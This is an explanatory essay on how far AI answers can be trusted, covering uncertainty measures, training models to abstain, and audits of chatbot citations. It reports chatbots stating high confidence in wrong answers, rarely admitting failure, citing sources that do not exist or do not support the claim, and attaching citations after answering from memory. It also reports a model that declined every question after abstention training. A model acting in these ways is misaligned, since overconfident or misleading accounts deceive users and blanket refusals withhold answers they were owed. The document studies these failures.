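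Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for the entropy of the raw wording. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced P(True), in which the model is given several of its own sampled answers and is asked whether its main answer is true. The probability it assigns to "True" serves as the confidence. The comparison used models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which are now old, and Farquhar and colleagues noted that P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

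An AUROC of 0.79 still means that, given one correct and one incorrect answer, the method ranks them in the wrong order about one time in five. Some mistakes come from how it groups answers by meaning. Asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. It also requires generating ten extra answers for every question and comparing them with each other.

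### Asking the model

Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is, even without access to its probabilities. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models how sure they were of their answers to 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some questions required spatial reasoning or precise arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

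Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one person's score may not be representative. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options with 25% confidence each time. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model, at 0.367. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation.

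A model can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in nearly all its answers. Where the evidence was easy to find, these answers averaged 98.5% confidence, but 83% were right. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated on this test. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence on the portrait task was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Someone who learned to trust the model's stated confidence on portraits would therefore trust it too much when asking questions.

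Part of the overconfidence seems to come from whether the conversation attributes an answer to the model or to the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own earlier message than when it appeared as the user's, depending on how the researchers asked. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore improves calibration without further training. Developers can also train models to be better calibrated. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that adds a Brier-score reward for stated confidence to the reward for correct answers.

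### Turning confidence into "I don't know"

A product can decline to answer when the model's confidence is too low, instead of leaving the user to interpret a percentage. Kalai and colleagues showed how the penalty for a wrong answer determines how confident a model should be before answering. Researchers have since tried to make models follow such a rule through training, prompting and separate filters.

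In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen-3-4B and Granite-3.3-2B, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and "I don't know" earned a reward that they varied. When that reward was 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% of questions to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. At the same setting, Granite declined every question.

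The rewards may explain Granite's collapse. Answering is the better choice only if the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2, which is 65% when r is 0.3. Granite was right on 47% of the questions when it had to answer. A model that couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones would do best to answer everything when the required confidence is below its overall accuracy and nothing when it is above. Granite came close to this pattern. It declined 7% of questions when the required confidence was 37.5%, 78% when it was 50% and 100% when it was 65%. Qwen must have had some ability to tell good answers from bad ones, because the answers it still gave were right 82% of the time. The test set had only about 100 questions, so these figures are rough.

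*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed only the prompt, which asks for an answer with a confidence score, states the payoffs (1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for declining) and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each refusal, the researchers made the model guess to check whether it was right to decline. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions under this prompt, and the share of its answers that were false fell from 53% to 36%. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right.

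The simpler method of ranking answers by stated confidence and showing only the top 56% did slightly better than I-CALM on the same model, with 32% of the shown answers false. I-CALM did better on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B. Telling the models only that they could say "I don't know" had erratic effects, and Llama then answered just 0.2% of the questions.

The models didn't seem to calculate expected scores. When Zong and colleagues raised the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, GPT-5 mini should have answered only when more than 99% sure, but its behaviour hardly changed. Raising the reward for declining had a much larger effect.

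Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared training Qwen3-14B to decline with leaving it unchanged and filtering its answers. They required confidence of 65% or 85%. Twelve reinforcement-learning runs across four training designs showed no consistent improvement from the changes tested. One difficulty is that this training compares several responses to the same question. If all of them are answers, a higher penalty lowers every score equally, so the model learns nothing about when to decline.

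The filtering worked better. As a baseline, they asked the original model whether each answer was true, then rescaled its scores using 500 other questions. Rescaling improved the Brier score from 0.31 to 0.19 but left the AUROC at 0.78. They then trained a version of the same model on 8,000 marked answers to predict which answers were correct. This selector raised the AUROC to 0.85. On TriviaQA, the model with the baseline filter answered 20.2% of the questions and got 23.0% of those wrong. With the selector, it answered 30.9% and got 14.5% of those wrong.

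All these methods also withhold some correct answers. The table shows results per 100 questions and compares each method with the same model simply answering. For Terven and colleagues, the comparison is with the same model given a prompt that allowed it to decline.

| Method and model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers lost per 10 errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen-3-4B (Jha and colleagues) | 67.5 → 48.0 | 32.5 → 10.3 | 9 |
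| Prompting, GPT-5 mini (Zong and colleagues) | 45 → 36 | 52 → 20 | 3 |
| Selector, Qwen3-14B (Terven and colleagues) | 45 → 26 | 34 → 4 | 6 |

The models and questions differ, so the table doesn't rank the methods, but it does show how the downside of refusing to answer varies. Instead of refusing when confidence is low, the system could search for evidence or pass the question to a person.

### Trust scores for individual tokens

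A refusal withholds a whole answer, even though often only a name or a number in it is wrong. *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova et al., 2026) scores each token separately by comparing a small "student" model with a large "expert" model. Both answer the same set of questions, and a student's token counts as correct if the expert wrote the same token in the same position. For each common token, the method examines the student's internal numerical features when it wrote that token and finds the direction that best separates matches from mismatches. A new token's position along this direction gives an estimate of how likely the expert would be to agree. Once these directions have been found, the student can run without the expert.

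The score therefore measures resemblance to another model, the expert, which Ermilova and colleagues write is "not treated as an oracle". Because matching is by position, a correct answer in a different word order counts as a disagreement. The method also scores only tokens that appeared at least 1,000 times in the preparation data. For Qwen3-8B on medical questions, that was 1,061 of 29,481 different tokens, so part of an unusual drug name could easily have no score.

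To judge whole responses, they combined the scores with ordinary token probabilities and entropies into 15 indicators and trained a classifier on them. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on correct and incorrect responses, so chance is 0.5. A simple classifier using all 15 indicators reached 0.66 to 0.84 on medical questions, depending on the student model. The average trust score alone reached only 0.49 to 0.57, so most of the improvement over chance came from combining indicators. AI judges decided which medical and mathematical responses were correct, so these results partly measure agreement between AI systems. The students' own judgements of their medical answers did not correlate with correctness, unlike those of the larger models in earlier work on self-assessment.

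### Errors that a model repeats

Repeated sampling detects when a model is guessing. If a model has never learned someone's birthday, it tends to give a different date each time, so the semantic entropy is high. The theorem on calibration and error concerns unlearned facts like this one, so the method is well suited to detecting a major cause of hallucination. But if the model has learned a falsehood, it will give the same wrong answer every time and the entropy will be zero.

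Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, a narrower meaning than NIST's, and claim to detect only those. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Probes that read the model's internal states scored much higher.

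Consistent errors also occur outside tests designed to provoke them. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that, on a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama 3 8B repeated about 12% of its hallucinations identically in all ten samples. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the answers that keep the same meaning every time are wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 samples on hard science and mathematics questions. On the science questions, high self-agreement occurred in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong.

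Retrieval can cause the same failure. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a filter that blocked answers if they changed between samples or rewordings, or shared few words with the documents supplied. When two documents contradicted each other, GPT-4o picked one side and repeated it, and the filter let through 7 of 10 such answers. When instructed to decline if the evidence was insufficient, the model declined in all ten cases, but it also refused 1 of 10 questions it could have answered. The samples were very small.

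### New subjects and long answers

Rescaled confidence is less reliable when real questions differ from the test questions. Terven and colleagues trained and calibrated their selector on TriviaQA, then applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. It answered 9.5% of them and got 43% of those wrong, so it scored worse than a system that declined everything. The ranking was affected much less than the percentages, with AUROC falling only from 0.85 to 0.79. Automatic marking had rejected some valid answers, and correcting a sample of them brought the score close to zero but not above it.

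Ermilova and colleagues' token-based classifier had similar trouble within a single subject. On mathematics, it scored 0.65 or 0.71, depending on the judge, when they mixed two batches of problems. It dropped to 0.52 and 0.50 when they trained it on one batch and tested it on the other, which had a very different share of correct answers. Semantic entropy avoids part of this problem because it needs no training examples, but someone still has to set the threshold for too much entropy.

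A single confidence score also can't show which claims in a long answer are doubtful. If a legal summary has five citations at 98% confidence and one at 40%, the average is about 88%, which looks reassuring but hides the citation that needs checking.

Researchers therefore split long answers into separate claims. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which one model extracts short, self-contained claims and a verifier scores each one. The system can then look for evidence on the doubtful claims or refer them to a person. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains the model itself to write its reasoning as claims with confidence attached.

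Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to check individual claims in longer texts. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The entropy of these answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. But with two questions per claim, checking a report of 30 claims would require 180 extra answers. The method would also miss an invented case that the model gives every time.

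### Whether agreement with another model is evidence

A second model can catch errors that the first one repeats, but their agreement is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time on questions with four options. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 3%, so an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If they instead tend to fail on the same questions, they might both be right on 60% and both wrong on 20%, choosing the same wrong option in 87% of the cases where both are wrong. An answer they agree on is then right only 78% of the time, not much better than the 70% from one model.

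*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same problem on broader tests. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of results and 42% on another, at least roughly twice the rate expected by chance. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors. As models improve, the remaining errors may therefore be the ones a second model is least likely to catch.

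A second model can still help detect errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured how unlikely one model's answer was according to a second model, which takes a single pass through the second model. On tests of general knowledge, trivia and school mathematics, this measure predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did. Semantic entropy did better still, but took ten to a hundred times as much computation per question, or more.

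Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If two models give incompatible answers to a factual question, at least one is wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which compared models on software tasks, calls agreement weak evidence of correctness because models share training data and defaults, but treats disagreement as strong evidence that something needs checking. A lawyer can therefore ask a second model about the six cases and first check any that the two models describe differently. If both describe the sixth case the same way, the lawyer still has to find it in a legal database.

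## The view that trust should follow sources that can be checked

A reader can check a legal database to see whether the sixth case exists, no matter which model wrote the summary or how confident it was. Some people generalize from this, arguing that if every claim comes with evidence a reader can inspect, the reader can believe the evidence and doesn't need to trust the model at all. On this view, the model is like a quick but careless research assistant, whose work is useful because someone else can check it.

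Wikipedia works on this principle. Almost anyone can edit it, and readers rarely know who wrote an article, but its rules require statements to have sources that others can consult. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) borrow the word "verifiability" from Wikipedia and treat it as a precondition for trusting a search engine that writes its own answers.

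A confidence score comes from the model whose answer is in doubt, so a falsehood the model has learned can score highly. A source such as a court's published judgment doesn't depend on what the model learned. An error rate goes out of date when the developer releases a new version, but a source that supports a claim will still support it after the developer has withdrawn the model.

### Proofs that a computer can check

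Mathematics comes closest to this ideal. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs as code. Part of it, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. Several results that AI systems produced in autumn 2026 came with proofs that Lean had checked. Mathematicians could accept these proofs without knowing how often the model hallucinates, because the kernel would have rejected a proof with an invented step. They do have to trust the kernel, but it is small enough for experts to examine.

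Lean checks only the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that it means what the mathematicians intended. The twin prime conjecture, for example, holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. One could try to write this as "for every number n, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than n, for which (p − q)² is at most 4." In ordinary arithmetic, that statement expresses the conjecture correctly. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 5 − 11 = 0, and any two different primes above n satisfy the condition if p is the smaller one. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines that establishes nothing about twin primes.

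A person who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement, the definitions it depends on and the list of axioms the proof uses. This is usually much less work than reading the proof.

Most factual claims have no such checker. Whether a court decided a case or a drug lowers blood pressure depends on what happened in the world and can't be derived from axioms. Ordinary sentences are also vague enough that a source can support one reading and contradict another. Software can test whether a link opens, whether a quotation appears word for word on the page and whether a case is in a database, but deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes judgement.

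### How a system finds its sources

Most systems that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation. The version that Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, built for their experiments is fairly typical:

1. Split a collection of documents into passages. Wallat and colleagues cut Wikipedia into pieces of 100 tokens and put the page's title at the start of each piece.
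2. Build an index of the passages, so that a search takes a fraction of a second.
3. Search the index for the user's question. They used BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight, and kept the top 30.
4. Rank these again with a slower and more precise method, and keep the best five.
5. Give the language model the question and the five passages. Their model, Cohere's Command R+, predicts which passages are relevant and which to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes it again with them.

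A chatbot that searches the web replaces the first three steps with a search engine. A research agent repeats the cycle many times, using what it has read to choose the next search.

Errors can enter at any step. Cutting a page into pieces may separate a rule from its exception, and a search that matches words can miss a passage that uses different ones. In the last step, the model can still draw on what it learned in training, because nothing restricts it to the five passages. The model also predicts the citation markers, just as it predicts the rest of the answer, so it can get them wrong in the same way.

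Some systems write the answer first and then look for pages to attach to it, instead of searching first. A reader who sees only the finished answer can't tell which kind of system produced it.

### When a source supports a claim

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test that many later audits use. A statement s is "attributable to identified sources" if the system provides a passage P with it and an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". Suppose P gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test, because a reader can work out his age from the two dates even though P doesn't mention it.

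The statement also has to make sense by itself. If a chatbot writes only "he was 25 years old", the judge must first use the conversation to fill in who and when. Readers can also disagree about what counts as common knowledge. In another example from Rashkin and colleagues, a source gives the running times of three films, and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. To accept it, a reader has to add up the three times and know that these films make up the trilogy.

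Liu and colleagues used this test to define two measures for a whole answer:

citation recall = statements with full support from their citations / statements that need support

citation precision = (F + P) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their sentence. P is the number that support only part of their sentence, counted only when the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single citation does. Liu and colleagues hold that every statement about the outside world needs support, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another.

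The table applies both measures to an imaginary answer about cycling. The first sentence adapts one of Liu and colleagues' examples.

| Sentence | Cited pages | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol. | A covers only the heart, B only cholesterol | Yes, from A and B together | 2 of 2 |
| It is easier on the knees than running. | C compares the prices of bicycles | No | 0 of 1 |
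| It also helps people sleep. | None | No | None to count |

One of the three sentences has full support, so recall is 33%. Two of the three citations count, so precision is 67%. A system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall and almost no precision. Precision can also fall when the citations become more useful to the reader. If the system added a page D that supported the whole first sentence, A and B would stop counting and precision would fall to 25%.

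Neither measure shows whether the sentences are true. Cycling may well help people sleep, even though this answer gives no evidence for it.

A citation can fail in four ways. The source may not exist. It may exist without supporting the claim. It may support the claim but be wrong itself. Or the model may have produced the claim without using the source and added the citation afterwards.

### Sources that do not exist

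Aljamaan (2024) tested six chatbots by asking each for ten references on each of ten medical topics. Google's Bard produced none, which left 500 references from the other five. About a third of these (169) had hallucinated titles, and 308 did not fit the topic's keywords. The study also used a scale that combined six bibliographic details with relevance, where higher scores are worse. ChatGPT 3.5 and Bing scored 11, Perplexity scored 7, and the research tools Elicit and SciSpace each scored 1.

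Those chatbots are now old, but the reason the products differed still applies. A model that writes a reference from memory has to reproduce a title, several names, a year and a page range, and can get any of them wrong, while a tool that searches a database of papers can copy the record.

However, searching doesn't guarantee a working link. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, reports a February 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked eight AI search tools to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its top three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37%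 for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 had citations that led to error pages.

The tools rarely indicated when they had failed. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, signaled uncertainty in only 15 of its 200 responses and never declined to answer. Paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more answers right than the free versions but also more wrong, because they declined less often. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies didn't ensure accurate citations. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner had a partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the paper.

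People rarely paste in a passage and ask where it came from, and the researchers ran each query only once, so the 60% figure is a poor estimate of how often everyday answers have bad citations. The test does show that a tool with access to a search engine can fail to find a page that the search engine finds easily.

An error page alerts the reader to an invented link, but if the link points to a real site, it can still harm the site's owner. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK found such links to its own site in answers on polarising topics, and worried that readers would think it had quietly removed the stories. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an audit by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports NRK's complaint.

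### Real sources that do not support the claim

In an early audit of this problem, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. The queries included old Google searches, essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, and Reddit questions submitted as soon as people posted them. Human judges found that, on average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision).

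The responses that seemed most helpful often had the least accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96 between perceived usefulness and citation precision. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because a system that copies sentences from web pages will usually cite them correctly, but the sentences may not answer the question.

The EBU's audit covered later products: the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked them 30 news questions in 14 languages, and journalists rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31% and accuracy in 20%.

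Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with about 18% for the other three assistants together (24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity). Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and it often credited a claim to a broadcaster without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. The EBU suspects that its own wording contributed, since each question began by telling the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary users seldom do. The judges worked for organisations whose reporting the assistants were using, so they had expertise in spotting misuse but also an interest in the result.

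The category includes missing and unverifiable sources as well as unsupported claims, but individual cases show how cited sources can fail to support claims. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF a detailed account of China's exports in which many of the numbers appeared in neither cited source. In answering Radio France's question about Elon Musk, Gemini credited its material to Radio France but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of it. Perplexity found nothing on the same subject on a Georgian broadcaster's site and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, the event had not happened. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that create an impression of research without supporting the claims.

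Assistants have improved since the BBC's earlier study. In the BBC's own part of the audit, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. More recently, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports on a paper from Washington University in St. Louis about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. About one in nine factual claims lacked support in the cited sources, though only a small fraction of these cases involved fabrication. Google replied that its summaries sometimes draw on several pages.

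The rate of one unsupported claim in nine is not directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' finding that half of sentences lacked full support, because a sentence can contain several claims. If a sentence makes three claims, each with an independent 8 in 9 chance of being supported, all three will be supported only 70% of the time. Some of the apparent progress since 2023 may therefore come from counting claims instead of sentences.

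### Sources that are themselves wrong

A citation can pass Rashkin and colleagues' test even if the source is false, because they deliberately leave source quality to other measures. In the EBU's audit, Perplexity took a claim about Tesla owners feeling ashamed at left-wing family dinners from a satirical column and gave no sign that it was a joke. ChatGPT and Copilot cited a website that Czech military intelligence had identified as spreading Russian disinformation.

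NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this kind of failure in July 2026. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, and put the 30 questions to six chatbots that could search the web. On average, the chatbots debunked the false claims roughly three quarters of the time. They let a false claim go unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. NPR counted search results as failing if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries shown with search results did worse than the links.

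A quarter is still a lot of failures, though the questions were chosen to be difficult and Google objected that people rarely ask them. Chatbots can also put a warning where few readers will see it. Meta AI credited a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The assistant mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

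Other tests had similar results. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time in January 2026. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported in July that chatbots were still citing propaganda from a banned source. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, tested several models on false claims and fake content circulating online. The models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles about this material, so publishing a correction doesn't ensure that a chatbot will use it.

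Repetition may be part of the cause. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) found that chatbots gave hoax sites the same weight as authoritative fact checks, and suggests that they treat a claim's frequency as a sign of agreement. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, found that AI tools are wrong more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. The sources are much better on subjects that fact-checkers have already covered. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test on claims that PolitiFact had rated, in which nearly 99% of the cited sources were generally credible. PolitiFact was also the most frequently cited source, so the models often had the answer available, which they would not have for breaking news.

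To judge a source, a reader may have to check another source that it cites. In the Musk answer, Gemini attributed a claim to a Wikipedia page, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. Following these citations would bring a reader closer to the evidence, but a reader without a subscription couldn't read the article.

### Citations added afterwards

Suppose a chatbot answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms it. The model may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have generated the answer from memory and then found a page that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call "post-rationalization". They call the citation correct in both cases but faithful only in the first. Under their definition, a citation is faithful only if the source was among the documents the model retrieved, supports the statement,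 and causally affected what the model wrote.

To look for it, they first had Command R+ answer a question with citations. They then took a short phrase that it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document, where it carried no relevant information, and ran the question again. Among the answers in which the phrase reappeared, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random one, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. A few matching words were often enough for the model to cite a document.

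In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and added a comparison with unaltered documents. When they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about the actor. They then copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

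This happened to 14%, 9% and 15% of the cited sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, but to only 3% on questions with ordinary web pages as sources. These figures are for passages that the model had retrieved but not cited. Wallat and colleagues found 57% for such passages. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models and planted phrases differed and Khan and Bhuyan counted every answer, whether or not the phrase reappeared.

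Their comparison also showed how the test could mislead. The model had already cited some passages for another sentence before anyone planted text in them. For these passages, counting citations anywhere in the new answer gave rates of 79% to 90%, but those rates didn't measure the effect of the planted text.

Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. The agents' citations were about as easy to move as the original model's, and R-Search's were slightly easier. The experiment could have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages. This isolates citation behaviour but does not show how the agents cite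 pages they find themselves.

On the view that trust should follow sources that can be checked, a correct citation is enough, so a reader who opens the source may not care how the model arrived at the citation. Lawyers often remember a rule and then look up a case to cite for it, and the case supports the rule just as well as if they had read it first. Wallat and colleagues reply that documents in law and medicine can be too complex for a quick check, so people also need to know whether the model used them properly.

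A citation is also weaker evidence when the system searches for it after writing the answer. For many false claims, a web search for supporting pages will find some, and it can pass over pages that disagree. A reader who checks only the cited page would never see those.

### What checking costs

The view works best when evidence is hard to find but easy to check. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert whom NPR interviewed, described a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the debunking, which he might never have found himself, and summarised it for him. But anyone who can't read Turkish would need a translation to check the summary, probably a machine translation.

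Ordinary checking takes time. If a report makes 30 claims, each with one citation, and it takes two minutes to open a page and find the relevant passage, checking them all takes an hour. That may still be much less than the research would have taken, but it uses up a good part of the time the reader hoped to save. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links at all.

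Spot checks save less work than one might expect. If three of 30 citations don't support their claims, someone who checks five at random has a 57% chance of missing all three. They would need to check 19 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and all 30 to be sure of finding all three.

Some products make sources harder to check. When NRK's journalists asked Perplexity how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar, it added 19 links to its answer but referred to only three of them. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked it about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, its answer came with articles about first-class train seats and an outbreak of mumps. Extra links can make an answer look better researched, but they also give readers more pages to rule out.

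Checking every citation doesn't reveal what an answer leaves out. In the EBU's audit, Gemini used two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy to answer a question about how long Vladimir Putin has been president. The Belgian evaluator objected that the answer didn't mention the two constitutional changes that had allowed Putin to stay in office. Citation recall would not detect this omission, because it covers only statements in the answer. Similarly, a legal summary could accurately describe six real cases but omit a seventh that overruled two of them.

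### Letting software check the citations

Defenders of the view reply that software can do most of the checking. The usual tool is a natural language inference model, a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another. It compares each claim with the cited passage and flags unsupported claims, so the reader opens the sources only for those.

Even an imperfect checker could save a lot of work. Suppose an AI system makes 100 claims and 11 of them lack support, roughly the rate in the study of Google's summaries. Suppose the checker catches 90% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the supported ones. It would flag about 14 claims. A reader who checked those would find ten of the 11 unsupported claims, and only about 1% of the remaining claims would lack support. If the checker caught only 60% of the unsupported claims, the reader would have about 11 claims to check, and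 about 5% of the rest would lack support. Both checkers would save readers a similar amount of time, so users couldn't tell from their workload whether they had a good one.

How well real checkers perform depends on the task. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center found that chatbots struggle at fact-checking but do better with curated evidence, which suggests that software is better at comparing a claim with a given passage than at establishing whether the claim is true. But a passage can be on the right subject without fully supporting the claim. As with the detectors that grade summaries, the difficult cases include paraphrases that slightly strengthen the original, such as "the court held" for "the court suggested", a difference that can lose a lawyer an argument.

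People don't always agree on these cases either. Rashkin and colleagues trained their human judges and gave them detailed guidelines, and still reported "moderate to high" rather than complete agreement. Some of a checker's apparent mistakes will therefore be cases that people would also dispute, and its accuracy score will depend partly on whose judgement the testers took as correct.

A model can repeat its own errors, so the checker should also be a different model from the one that wrote the answer, or at least work separately from it. Asking the same model to look again can still help. Caulfield recommends telling a chatbot to go back over the evidence and sources and summarise them, and finds that the second answer is usually better. This takes only one more message, but it gives the user no independent evidence that the second answer is right.

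Developers can build a checker into the product and block any sentence that fails. This would remove many unsupported claims, but it would also favour answers that stay close to the wording of their sources. Liu and colleagues suspected that this closeness makes answers less useful. The checker also wouldn't catch claims taken from a bad source. Perplexity's line about Tesla owners would pass because it appears in the satirical column.

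## The view that trust should follow an explanation of how the answer was produced

On this view, trust in an answer should depend on a faithful explanation of how the model arrived at it. Many answers have no source that a reader could consult. No published page states whether a particular patient's headache is dangerous, or how a court would read a contract clause drafted yesterday. A model has to work these answers out, and a reader may reasonably want to know whether it did.

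The case for this view is strongest when conditions change. Error rates and confidence scores both depend on past tests, so they can be misleading when new questions differ from the old ones, as Terven and colleagues found when they moved their selector from trivia to Google searches. Someone who understands a process can often predict where it will fail. For example, a thousand correct readings in a hospital don't show how a thermometer will behave in a freezer, but an engineer who knows that its battery weakens in the cold can predict the problem without testing it there.

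Knowing how an answer was produced would also let readers distinguish between answers that look alike. Suppose a chatbot gives a politician's age at death. It may have recalled the age from an obituary, calculated it from two dates, or made up a number to complete the sentence, and the wording could be identical in each case. A recalled age is as reliable as the obituary, and a calculated one is as reliable as the dates and the subtraction, but an invented one gives readers no reason to trust it.

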